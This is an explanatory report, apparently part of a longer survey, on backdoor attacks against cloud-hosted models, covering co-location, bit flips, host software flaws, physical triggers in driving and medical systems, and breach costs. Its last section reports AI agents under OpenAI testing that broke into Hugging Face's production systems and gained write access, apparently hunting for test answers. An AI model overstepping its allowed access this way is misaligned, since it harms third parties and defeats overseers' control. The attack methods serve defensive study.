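*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on Microsoft's Azure Functions. The attacking account ran 64 small applications, which covered an average of 230 machines, and it shared a machine with the victim in all five attempts. The experiments cost under $25 in total. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. On average, the attacker reached 1.8 of the machines running the victim's function, which had run on at most four machines in earlier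 tests.

In both serverless studies, a paying customer could run code on the same machine as a chosen customer's code for about the price of a meal. The researchers controlled the victim accounts in both studies, and each study covers one provider at one time. Providers can change their placement rules without notice, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

### From a shared machine to a changed model

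Co-location can be enough to steal secrets. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024), by the same four researchers as the Cloud Run study, reports an attack that recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a secret number that another container used to make digital signatures. The attack took an average of 19 seconds, and the secret leaked through the processor cache that the two containers shared.

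That attack reads information without altering anything. To plant a backdoor, the attacker also needs memory whose bits Rowhammer can flip, and none of these measurement studies tried to flip any. A 100% co-location rate therefore meets only one of the four conditions for the backdoor attack.

Time is one obstacle, since surveying memory for weak cells can take hours or days. Cloud Run shuts down idle containers within about 15 minutes, and any change to a model in a container's memory is lost when the container stops. A busy model can stay loaded for longer, and an attacker can keep their own container busy too. The attacker would still have to find weak cells and get the victim's weights into them before the platform moved or stopped either container.

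A survey of a machine would stay useful for longer on some platforms than on others. Cloud Run tends to return an account's containers to the same preferred machines, so an attacker could survey one of those machines and wait for the victim to come back. Roy and colleagues assumed this kind of stability in ROBBIN. Shao and colleagues found that on Azure Functions, a function started on a completely different set of machines after a pause, so an attacker would often have to repeat the survey.

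Isolation also varies. Cloud Run's older environment runs containers on a shared operating-system kernel, with gVisor between each container and the kernel to restrict the container's access to it. This setup is closer than separate virtual machines to the desktop experiments, in which both programs ran under one copy of Linux. Those experiments are still far from showing that the attack works on Cloud Run, since gVisor may block some of the methods they used and the servers probably have error-correcting memory.

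We can also learn little about large models from these measurements. Varadarajan and colleagues rented mostly small virtual machines, and the largest containers in the main Cloud Run tests had 4 GB of memory. That is enough for the image classifiers in most backdoor experiments but too little for many language models, which usually run on GPU machines. None of these studies measured placement on GPU machines. A provider has fewer of them, so an attacker might reach a particular victim more easily, as in the smaller regions in 2015. But each attempt would cost more, and a customer who rents a whole machine for a large model may have no neighbours.

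### What the providers did about placement

Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to Google in August 2023. Google classed them as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. Microsoft did not class the Azure Functions result as a vulnerability. It told Shao and colleagues that it already had defences against side channels, though such defences do not stop bit flips.

Neither response mentions changing how the provider places customers. Both research teams suggest such changes, and Shao and colleagues tested one, called Double-Dip, in a simulation of 100 machines. It puts a customer's new function on a machine the customer already uses, if there is room, and otherwise on the machine with the fewest other customers. The chance of co-location fell from 49.5% to 5.6% with five attacking accounts, and from 100% to 30.6% with 50. Random placement was a poor defence in their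 tests because an attacker who launched enough functions eventually reached every machine.

Customers can avoid sharing hardware with strangers by renting a dedicated machine. Shao and colleagues estimated the cost for a service that handles 30 million short requests a year. On AWS, the serverless version would cost about $17 a month and the cheapest dedicated machine $323, compared with $33 and $444 on Azure. A bank might think the extra cost worth paying, but a small company with a little-used model probably would not. The difference would be much smaller for a company whose model already needs a large machine all day.

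### Software flaws on AI platforms

An attacker who gets through the software that separates customers doesn't need weak memory cells. Wiz, a cloud security company, found several flaws in this kind of software on AI platforms by signing up as an ordinary customer and running its own model or job.

In April 2024, Wiz described two weaknesses at Hugging Face, which hosts models and runs them for customers. A customer could upload a model that ran the customer's own code on the inference service, and Wiz used this to gain wider access that put other customers' private models at risk. The second weakness was in the service that builds and runs customers' applications. Those applications shared a store of software images, and Wiz found that one customer could overwrite images belonging to others. An attacker who read a private model would learn its weights, while one who replaced an image could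 change the software that loads and runs a model. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix both problems.

A flaw at Replicate, another company that runs customers' models, exposed requests and answers instead of stored weights. Wiz reported it in January 2024 and published its findings that May, after Replicate had fixed it. A customer's container could reach the shared queue that carried requests, so an attacker could have read other customers' prompts and altered their results.

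The Replicate case shows that an attacker can get the effect of a backdoor without touching the model. Someone who controlled the queue could change only the answers to requests containing a chosen pattern. To the user, this would look the same as a backdoored model, but a check of the weights would find nothing wrong. Wiz did not report anyone doing this.

Wiz researchers gained broader access at SAP AI Core, a service for training and running business models. Starting from an ordinary training job, they obtained administrator rights over the cluster of machines, along with customers' private AI files and passwords for other cloud services. They could also modify software images in SAP's internal stores. An attacker with that access could probably have planted a backdoor in a customer's model or in the software around it. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them in July 2024, and Wiz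 said no customer data had been compromised.

A flaw in a widely used component can affect many providers at once. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, had a critical flaw (CVE-2025-23266) that let a malicious container take control of the computer it ran on. NVIDIA listed data tampering among the possible effects, and Wiz, which discovered the flaw, warned that an attacker could steal or manipulate the models of other customers on the same machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in July 2025, but providers had to install the new version of the toolkit to be protected.

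The NVIDIA flaw can be used only against tenants on the same computer, so the placement studies apply directly to it. A tenant who managed to share a computer with a chosen victim and then took over that computer could rewrite the victim's model in memory. GPUBreach and GPUThor gained similar control by flipping bits in a graphics card. The flaws at SAP and Hugging Face were more serious in one respect, because they opened shared stores and management systems to an attacker who might never have run on the victim's machine.

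### Software flaws compared with bit flips

For most attackers, write access to a stored model would be far more useful than Rowhammer. They could retrain the whole model on poisoned data, as Gu and colleagues did, instead of searching for a few bits that lie on weak memory cells. Unlike a change in memory, the backdoor would survive a restart and reach every machine that later loaded the file.

The stored file is also the attacker's main risk. A customer who recorded its hash beforehand can detect the change. The storage service may have a record of who wrote the file and when, and an older copy may survive for comparison. These checks work only if someone runs them, and an attacker who can also replace the software image could remove a check that runs inside that image. It is safer for the customer to keep the hash and run the comparison somewhere the serving platform cannot write to.

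A change in memory leaves the model file and its hash intact, whether the attacker flipped bits with Rowhammer or took over the host computer. Taking over the host leaves more evidence, because it usually involves running unexpected programs or using unusual privileges, which security software may record. With Rowhammer, the attacker's program reads its own memory very often, which few providers are likely to treat as suspicious, although error-correcting memory may log the errors it finds.

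Providers can also fix flaws in software faster than flaws in memory chips. When Replicate changed its network, it closed the flaw for every customer. A provider that learns its memory chips are vulnerable has to replace them, slow them down or rely on protections that researchers may later get around. But new software flaws keep appearing, and customers cannot know which ones the provider has not yet found.

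An attacker could combine the two routes. Bit-flip attacks usually require white-box knowledge of the model, and a flaw that only lets one customer read another's files would provide it. Reports of read-only access are therefore more serious than they may seem, even when the provider is sure that nobody could have changed a model.

### The record of real attacks

None of the attack papers or placement studies discussed here reports a tenant backdooring another customer's served model outside a test. In the Wiz cases, the researchers showed what an attacker could have reached, but they did not report finding a customer's model that someone else had altered.

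The absence of publicly reported cases is some evidence that the attack does not happen, but its strength depends on how likely someone would be to notice an attack and make it public. For example, if ten attacks had happened and each independently had a 50% chance of becoming public, all ten would stay hidden only about once in a thousand times. The absence of reports would then be strong evidence that there had not been ten attacks. If each had only a 1% chance of becoming public, all ten would stay hidden about 90% of the time, so the absence of reports would be almost no evidence against ten attacks.

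For a backdoor placed in memory, the true figure is probably nearer the low end. The customer sees only an occasional wrong answer, which models also give without any attacker. By the time someone investigates, the platform may have restarted the container and loaded clean weights from the original file. The customer cannot inspect the physical memory, and the provider usually has no reason to examine a customer's weights. A company that did find such an attack might prefer not to announce it.

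The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence that cruder attacks have not happened. Customers would notice if a model's accuracy fell to random guessing, and a provider would notice if GPUs kept crashing, although either might blame faulty hardware. A backdoor in a stored file should also be easier to find, since the file can still be inspected later.

A more reassuring explanation for the lack of reports is that the attack is difficult and criminals have easier ways to make money. Someone who wants a model to accept a fraudulent document may find it easier to bribe an employee, steal a password or keep submitting altered documents until one gets through. This seems likely to be true of most attackers today, but it is a judgment about their motives and the effort involved, and the lack of reports is not enough to confirm it.

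## Studies of driving and medical imaging

Many warnings about backdoors mention cars and hospitals. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, a 2025 news article, suggests that the one-bit attack could make vehicles crash and might cause harm through medical imaging. Li and colleagues, who designed the attack, did not test it on vehicles or medical imaging, though they did test it on a set of traffic sign photographs.

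Qiang Zeng, who led the OneFlip team, told SecurityWeek that the practical risk is high if an attacker knows the model's weights and shares a machine with it, although his paper calls the practical risk low. Besides meeting those two conditions, the attacker has to get the trigger onto a road or into a patient's images.

Most studies of driving and medicine plant the backdoor by poisoning training data instead of flipping bits. Their results are still relevant to bit-flip attacks because a model's answers depend on its weights, not on how those weights were set. But poisoned training data can include the trigger at many sizes, in many positions and under different light. Most of the bit-flip experiments used a digital pattern pasted into the image, so a backdoor made that way might not be triggered by a physical object on the road.

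### A sticker on a stop sign

In 2017, Gu and colleagues attacked a network that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They trained it on 8,612 American images, some of which they had poisoned. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. When the trigger was a yellow square, the network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. The rate was 93.7% with a picture of a flower and 94.2% with one of a bomb.

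Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% before the attack and between 87.1% and 90.2% afterwards. But the network with the bomb backdoor recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%. An owner who checked each class separately would probably have noticed this drop.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They made sure no cars were around and removed the note afterwards. This showed that a cheap physical object could work as a trigger, but the test used one photograph of one sign, and no vehicle acted on the result. A moving car's camera captures a sign in many frames as the car approaches, and the car may also have a map that marks the junction.

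The backdoor was weaker after Gu and colleagues retrained the network on signs from another country, Sweden. The trigger lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, so the network still classified most triggered signs correctly.

### Cones and mud on the road

Later studies covered lane detection, in which a model finds the lane boundaries so the car can steer between them. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as a trigger, one upright and one on its side, close together near the edge of the next lane. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a standard set of highway images, and trained four kinds of lane-detection model on the altered set.

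To measure the effect, the researchers compared the true direction of travel with the direction implied by the lanes the model detected. With the cones in view, the backdoored models were wrong by an average of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, depending on the model. Unaltered models shown the same cones were wrong by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees, so the cones alone did not cause the large errors. On clean images the backdoored models did about as well as the unaltered ones. Even 20 poisoned images produced average errors of 16 to 25 degrees.

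Han and colleagues then tested the attack on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and an unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, steered left and hit roadside trees. Of the driving studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing an injury, because a backdoored model caused a physical collision. However, they report the vehicle tests through pictures and videos, and do not say how many runs they made or how many ended in a collision.

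The cone trigger also depends on careful placement. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested a version of the cone attack under changing conditions. On one model, its success score fell from 94% to 55% when the cones moved and to 51% in bright sunlight.

Those lower scores may mean that the attack almost completely failed. The score is the share of lane points that the model places close to where the attacker wants them. An older kind of trigger, a white patch in the corner of the image, scored about 53% on another model under all nine conditions tested. This suggests that an attack can score about half even when the trigger has no effect, perhaps because many points count as correct for both the true lanes and the false ones.

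Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor, BadLANE, to respond to scattered brown pixels in almost any shape, such as those mud produces in an image. Its average success rate was 83% to 95% across four models under the same changing conditions. They then put a backdoored model on a JetBot, a small robot car, and drove it along a straight indoor track. The attack succeeded if the robot left its lane. Each figure from the robot test comes from 20 runs.

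| Condition | Level camera | Camera tilted down | Bright light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mud-patterned stickers on the road | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Dirty camera lens | 85% | 85% | 75% |

These are the clearest physical results for lane detection, because they include a count of runs and a comparison without the trigger. The experiment tested the robot's camera, model and steering together. But the robot moved at 1 km/h, and its simple control program only followed the detected lanes. All 180 runs also used the backdoored model, so they do not show how often mud would cause errors in an unaltered model.

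Mud is an awkward trigger for an attacker. Because mud is common on roads, the attacker might not need to place it, but it would also activate the backdoor when nobody intended it to. If a company's cars kept leaving their lanes on muddy roads, the company would soon investigate.

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add more realistic mud and cones to the training data. With mud, their average success scores were 81% to 95% on TuSimple and 67% to 76% on CULane, which has busier city scenes. They then photographed real cones on closed roads, by day and by night, and scored 57% on 100 images.

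Liao and colleagues take the 57% as a sign of a real threat. But they define success as Zhang and colleagues do, so if the 57% is also a share of lane points, it may be little better than the score of a model that ignores the cones. They tested one model on photographs and did not drive a vehicle.

### Newer driving models

Recent research has moved on to models that interpret the whole scene or choose the car's actions. One type is the vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that used a red balloon as the trigger to make the model answer with an instruction to accelerate suddenly. The attack succeeded 89.5% of the time on the model LLaVA-1.5, with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. The tests also included 100 photographs of people holding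 real balloons.

Other researchers have looked for less noticeable triggers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with wording in another language, and the backdoor activates only when both are present. This makes accidental activation less likely, but the attacker has to control both something the camera sees and part of the model's text input. A dangerous answer from any of these models matters only if another part of the car acts on it.

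Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, attacked a driving system in which a video world model predicts the next few frames of the road and a planner uses the prediction to choose a path. In 5% of the training clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the first four frames but not the next four, so the world model learned to predict that such riders disappear.

When the rider was present in all four input frames, the world model erased the rider from its prediction in 92.5% of cases. The planner chose to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of cases, and both errors occurred together in 86.2%. The rider remained in the prediction in the other 7.5% of cases, but the planner still chose to keep going in more than half of those (4.1% of all cases). Some of the unsafe choices may have had another cause, such as a planner that handles riders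 badly even without an attack. The system only planned paths for recorded scenes, so the test could not show whether a later frame would have made it brake in time.

Researchers can study that kind of question in a simulator because the simulated car's actions affect what happens next. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the attacker controls two nearby cars, and the trigger is how they move, such as passing the victim's car on both sides at once. The backdoored driving agent then suddenly turns left. The table gives the share of trips that the agent failed to complete in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The ranges cover three movement patterns, with 100 trips for each.

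| Difficulty | Unaltered agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

The trigger clearly made failure more likely, though the table has no figures for an unaltered agent surrounded by the same two cars. The agent also received its speed, its heading and information about its surroundings directly from the simulator, so it did not need to interpret camera images. The experiment therefore tests whether a bad decision leads to a failed trip, while most of the lane-detection work tests how a trigger corrupts what the car perceives.

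The poisoned agent also tended to react to movements that resembled the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two. The researchers reduced this by adding training examples that paired similar movements with the correct response. A backdoor made by flipping a few bits involves no such training, so it can't be made more specific in this way.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies a different type of attack, but its results give a rough idea of how often a wrong perception changes what a car does. The attacker plants no backdoor and instead sends false data to cars that share sensor data. In a simulation where the victim's car perceived, planned and drove continuously, the false data made it brake needlessly on 9 of 12 roads. When the attacker tried to make a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the way, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases and without delay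 in the other six. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact.

### Which driving functions use the cloud

Cars generally use onboard computers to run the models that steer and brake, as the JetBot did. If a car travelling at 100 km/h relied on a remote server, a two-second loss of connection would leave it without guidance for about 56 metres. Manufacturers use cloud services for work that can tolerate a delay, such as training models, building maps, planning routes, analysing recordings and answering spoken questions. The exact division varies between companies.

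An attacker who shares a cloud machine can directly alter a route planner or a voice assistant, but not the lane detector in a moving car. A bad route could send someone down an unsuitable road, but the car would still use its own sensors to decide when to brake. The crash that people fear, at a stop sign, would require an altered model inside the vehicle.

An attacker could reach cars indirectly by attacking the driving model during training. Cai and colleagues showed on desktop computers that bit flips during fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in the saved weights. If a manufacturer fine-tuned a driving model on a machine it shared with strangers, an ordinary software update might carry the backdoor to every car. The backdoor would have to go undetected in the manufacturer's release tests and still work after any further compression of the model for the car's computer. This route is plausible,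 but the driving studies covered here did not test it.

Researchers have tested many times, mostly on images, whether a trigger causes a driving model to misperceive what is in front of it. Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a wrong perception causes a vehicle to leave its lane, with one reported collision. Researchers have assumed, but not tested, that a cloud attacker could get the altered weights into a car, that a production car's other sensors and its driver would fail to correct the mistake, and that someone would be hurt as a result.

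### Backdoors in medical image models

Medical studies use similar methods but measure only the model's output. *BadToken* (2025) attacks models that write text about images, including models that draft a diagnosis from a chest X-ray. The researchers prepared the attack using 2,000 X-rays paired with diagnoses written by GPT-4. Their trigger was an "L", the mark commonly used to show the left side of the body. The backdoored model added harmful diagnostic advice to its answer for 98% of images containing the trigger.

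The test set had only 50 images, so 98% means 49 of them, and the true rate could be as low as about 89%. One clean image in 50 also received the harmful advice, but the true rate of false activation could be anywhere from near zero to about 11%.

An "L" has an advantage as a trigger because hospital staff may add it themselves during normal work. It has the same drawback as mud on the road. A backdoor that responded to the ordinary marker would affect every patient whose X-ray carried one, and doctors would quickly notice a problem. To target one patient, an attacker would need a marker with an unusual shape or position, and the model would have to distinguish it from the normal ones.

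*Birds look like cars* (2025) studies PIP-Net, an image classifier designed to show which parts of an image led to its answer. The researchers planted backdoors in versions that classify skin lesions and abnormal bone X-rays. They used four triggers and placed one in a random corner of each image. Adding a trigger changed the answer for about 85% of the images. This figure counts any change, so it could include a few cases where the trigger corrected a mistake.

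The researchers also measured how the model's explanations changed under two forms of the attack, which they call "disguising" and "red herring". This matters in hospitals because a doctor might accept a surprising answer if the highlighted part of the image looks reasonable. The explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it is not an independent check.

Developers train foundation models on large collections of data and then adapt them to many tasks. A hospital can adapt one by learning a "prompt", here a small set of numbers that steers the model while its weights stay fixed. The prompt gives an attacker another place to hide a backdoor. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers an attacker who supplies a backdoored prompt, either as a dishonest service provider or through a public repository. Checking the model's weights would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the prompt. The attacker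 must still add the trigger to the image when the hospital uses the model.

### From the scanner to the clinician

A typical hospital scanner sends its images to the hospital's archive. Gateway software forwards a copy to the cloud-hosted tool, often after removing the patient's name. The tool sends its result to the archive or to the list of cases waiting for a radiologist. Skin images can take a much shorter route, since a patient may photograph a mole with a phone and upload the picture.

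The easiest way for an attacker to add a trigger is to place it in front of the camera. A patient could draw a mark beside a mole to support a false insurance claim. For an X-ray, someone could place a small metal object on the body, or a staff member could use an unusual side marker. Resizing, cropping or compressing the image before it reaches the model might weaken the trigger.

An attacker would need access to the image file to add a faint digital pattern of the kind used in OneFlip. A dishonest employee or malicious software on the archive or gateway might have that access. But someone who can edit the file could also paint out a tumour without a backdoor. The backdoor would help mainly if the attacker wanted the tool to give a wrong result while the image still looked normal to a radiologist.

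Whether a clinician would catch an error caused by a backdoor depends on how the imaging tool is used. If a radiologist reads every image before looking at the tool's output, they should notice when it misses an obvious fracture, but they might overlook a small early cancer, especially if they usually find the tool reliable. If the tool determines which scans a radiologist reads first, a false "normal" could delay treatment even though a radiologist eventually reads the scan. If the tool clears some images without human review, no clinician would catch the error.

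The medical studies have tested whether a trigger causes a wrong answer on stored images. They have not tested whether the trigger would still work after an image passed through a hospital's systems, whether a clinician would act on the wrong answer, or whether a patient would be harmed. The backdoors in these studies were planted through training data or prompts, not through bit flips. Medicine is more exposed than driving in one respect, because a cloud-hosted diagnostic tool runs the model that gives the answer in the cloud, where an attacker on the same machine might reach it.

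### Errors in 10,000 ordinary inputs

A backdoor can also harm people who never encounter the trigger, by making the model less accurate on clean inputs. The ten-flip backdoor in *Don't Knock*, by Tol and colleagues, lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy by 2.74 percentage points. On 10,000 clean inputs, errors would rise by a third, from 822 to 1,096. Li and colleagues report an average loss of 0.06 points for OneFlip, which would add about six errors on the same number of inputs.

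Both rates come from general image tests. Tol and colleagues used CIFAR-10, and OneFlip's average covers four datasets, only one of which, a set of traffic signs, relates to driving. A medical model might lose more accuracy or less. The estimate of six errors also holds only if the attacker flips one bit and nothing else. When Roy and colleagues tried OneFlip on real memory, unintended flips lowered a model's clean accuracy by about 41 points in the worst case, which would mean roughly 4,100 extra errors.

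If the attacker used the trigger on one patient among those 10,000, the first attack would cause 274 accidental errors alongside the intended one, and the second would cause 6. Some would be false alarms and others missed diseases, and clinicians would catch some of each. A car camera that takes 30 frames a second records 10,000 images in less than six minutes of driving. Many of the camera errors would do no harm because the next frame might be right, but a scan may be read only once.

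The same errors can expose the attack. If the owner of the ResNet-20 tests it on 1,000 new labelled images, the expected number of errors is 110 rather than 82. Chance typically changes that count by about nine, so the owner has good reason to investigate. Six extra errors in 10,000 would be much harder to notice, because chance typically changes that count by about 27. Hospitals face a further delay because they may not learn the correct answer until a biopsy or a later scan.

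Giving the model the same images every day and comparing its answers with the earlier ones makes a small change easier to detect. An unaltered model should normally repeat its answers, so even one difference deserves attention. If an attack changes six answers in every 10,000, a fixed set of 1,000 images has about a 45% chance of including an affected image, and a set of 10,000 would almost certainly include one.

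## Evidence of harm to providers and their customers

A wrong answer from a backdoored model can harm the platform provider that rents out the machine, the business that runs its model there, and the person the answer concerns. Suppose a lender uses a hosted model to check photographs of payslips, and the model accepts a forged payslip because the photograph contains the trigger. The lender loses the money it pays out. If the fraudster applied in someone else's name, that person may spend months clearing a debt they never took on. The provider still collects its fee and may never hear about the fraud.

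The provider starts to lose money once someone traces the fault to its hardware. It then has to investigate, replace memory or turn on protections that slow the machine down, and answer worried customers, some of whom may leave. The business using the model has to look for other wrong decisions and may have to explain itself to a regulator. The person affected by a wrong decision has probably never heard of the provider and is the least likely to find out what happened.

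Adding the three losses can count the same money twice. If the lender pays the victim of the identity theft €5,000, that loss moves from the victim to the lender, and the total damage stays the same.

Nobody has reported a real-world backdoor attack on a neural network served from a shared cloud platform, so any estimate of the losses to providers and their customers has to start from other kinds of breach and from the rules on who pays.

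### How far one altered copy spreads the harm

Suppose a business's model answers a million requests a day, and an altered copy stays in memory for three days. If the business runs only one copy, all three million requests go through the altered weights. If the platform spreads requests evenly over ten copies and the attacker has changed one, only a tenth of them do. The table uses the drops in clean accuracy that Li and colleagues measured for OneFlip in simulation and Tol and colleagues measured for their ten-flip backdoor.

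| Over three days | Only copy altered | One of ten copies altered |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the altered copy answers | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Extra errors on clean inputs, 0.06 points lost | 1,800 | 180 |
| Extra errors on clean inputs, 2.74 points lost | 82,200 | 8,220 |
| Chance that one triggered input reaches the altered copy | 100% | 10% |

Most of the harm that spreads this way is accidental, since a fraudster may need only one triggered input.

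Running separate copies of a model protects some people better than others. A hospital normally sends a patient's scan once, so if one of ten copies has been altered, the scan has a 10% chance of reaching it. A lender that lets applicants resubmit their documents gives a fraudster more chances, and after 22 attempts the chance that at least one reaches the altered copy is about 90%.

A backdoor can also harm several businesses at once, because many hosts use the same loaded weights of a popular public model to answer requests from different businesses. If those weights were altered, several businesses' customers could get wrong answers, and each business might think the problem was its own. Giving each business a separate copy would keep one altered copy from affecting the others, but it takes more memory and so costs more. It would not help if the backdoor were in the stored file that all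 the copies are loaded from.

### What breaches have cost other companies

Papers on backdoor attacks often say that attacks damage the provider's reputation, mostly without evidence. Economists have measured a similar harm from ordinary security breaches, usually with event studies. An event study compares a company's share price around the day of the news with the price predicted from the rest of the market. If the shares fall by 2% when the predicted fall was 1%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −1%, which is a loss of $1.5 billion for a company worth $150 billion.

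Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied attacks on listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. They start from a theoretical case in which everyone is rational and already knows how exposed each company is. In that case, a financially sound company pays for the clean-up after a successful attack, but its reputation does not change, because customers and investors had already allowed for the risk. If shareholders lose much more than the cost of the clean-up, people have probably learned from the attack that the company was riskier than they thought.

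In the study, when attackers took personal financial information, such as card numbers, shareholders' losses were much larger than the company's out-of-pocket costs. Insurance Journal (2018), reporting on an earlier version of the study, puts the average loss in these cases at a little under $1.5 billion of market value. Sales growth fell by more than 3% on average and by more than 5% at retailers. The companies also borrowed more and invested less, and their credit ratings fell.

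A few very large companies can dominate an average in dollars. The summary of the 2018 version, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues), reports the fall in sales growth only for large companies and retailers, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to what would happen to a small model host.

The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is a well-known example. *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), puts the direct costs, including legal settlements, at $292 million. That is less than a fifth of the $1.58 billion fall in Target's earnings before interest and taxes, from $5.52 billion to $3.94 billion. NBER attributes the whole fall to the breach, but this overstates the breach's effect because Target was also losing heavily on its new stores in Canada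 then.

The large losses in this research came from stolen financial data, but a backdoor in a served model changes the model's answers and need not expose such data. The research also covers only attacks that became public, and a backdoor can't damage the provider's reputation if nobody discovers it.

### Would customers leave a cloud provider?

A company that stops trusting a large cloud provider may find it harder to leave than a Target shopper would, because leaving can mean moving years of data, rewriting software and retraining staff. It also has few alternatives, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of the market. These providers buy their memory chips from the same few manufacturers and many of their GPUs from NVIDIA, so customers who left because a type of chip was vulnerable to Rowhammer might end up using the same chip at another provider.

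The best-known large breach on rented cloud machines happened at the bank Capital One. In 2019, an intruder got through the bank's misconfigured firewall and copied data on about 106 million people from storage the bank rented from AWS. AWS said its infrastructure had worked as designed. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million, and the bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle its customers' claims. AWS's sales rose from $35 billion in 2019 to $45 billion in 2020, according to Amazon's accounts.

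This suggests that a large provider can suffer little visible harm from a well-known breach on its platform. The evidence is limited, though, because the pandemic raised demand for cloud services in 2020, and most people blamed the bank. A confirmed attack through shared memory would be harder for a provider to explain, since customers pay it to keep them isolated from one another. In Kamiya and colleagues' terms, customers would learn something new from such an attack about the risk at that provider, and perhaps at every provider with similar hardware.

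Smaller hosts are probably more exposed to losing customers. Several companies may offer the same public model through similar interfaces, and a customer can sometimes switch by changing an address and an account key. In ease of switching, these hosts are more like Target than AWS is. But their customers are mostly businesses, which may consider how a host responded before deciding to leave.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

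In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model host where Wiz had earlier found security flaws. The agents were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and had verified that its software packages were clean. It was still investigating whether the intruders had reached customers' data. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

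A longer report followed on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the intruders accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some records of searches. Hugging Face said they had reached no other customer material.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that the five datasets cover only the customer content involved, and that the intrusion went much further. The agents reached an internal database, production machines and some source code stores, and obtained write as well as read access, so they could have done more than they did. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released, but Dubach warns against treating that as proof that nobody could have made one.

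An intruder who can write to the storage where a host keeps a customer's model could replace the model with a backdoored copy. Hugging Face's findings are good evidence that this did not happen to its public models, because the company could inspect the stored files afterwards.

Hugging Face did much of the clean-up, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside investigators, but its customers also had work to do. According to NVIDIA, more than 200,000 companies use the platform. If one in ten spent an hour replacing tokens and checking accounts, the total would be 20,000 hours, nearly all at companies whose data the intruders had not touched.

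Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build better defences. He did not sue. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The computing power would have contributed to future security, but it might not have compensated customers for the time they spent on precautions.

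In September, NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The year before, Hugging Face had turned down an NVIDIA investment that would have valued it at $7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune put Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year, so NVIDIA agreed to pay about 86 times annual revenue. A buyer at that price is paying mainly for what it expects the company to become. The higher price is therefore not evidence that the break-in did no harm, because NVIDIA might have offered the same amount or more without it.

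NVIDIA has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face and expects to do so in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

Figures for paying customers before and after July would be better evidence of reputational harm, especially if compared with the same figures for similar hosts. NVIDIA's announcement gives only current totals, including 18 million users, many of whom may use the platform for free. The case therefore shows that a break-in at a model host creates work for the host and its customers, but not whether customers left.

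### Who would know there had been an attack?

Hugging Face had far more evidence than the victim of a memory backdoor would have. Its monitoring detected the intruders, and its investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions, but it still didn't know whose AI was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face learned the source partly because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal would not do.

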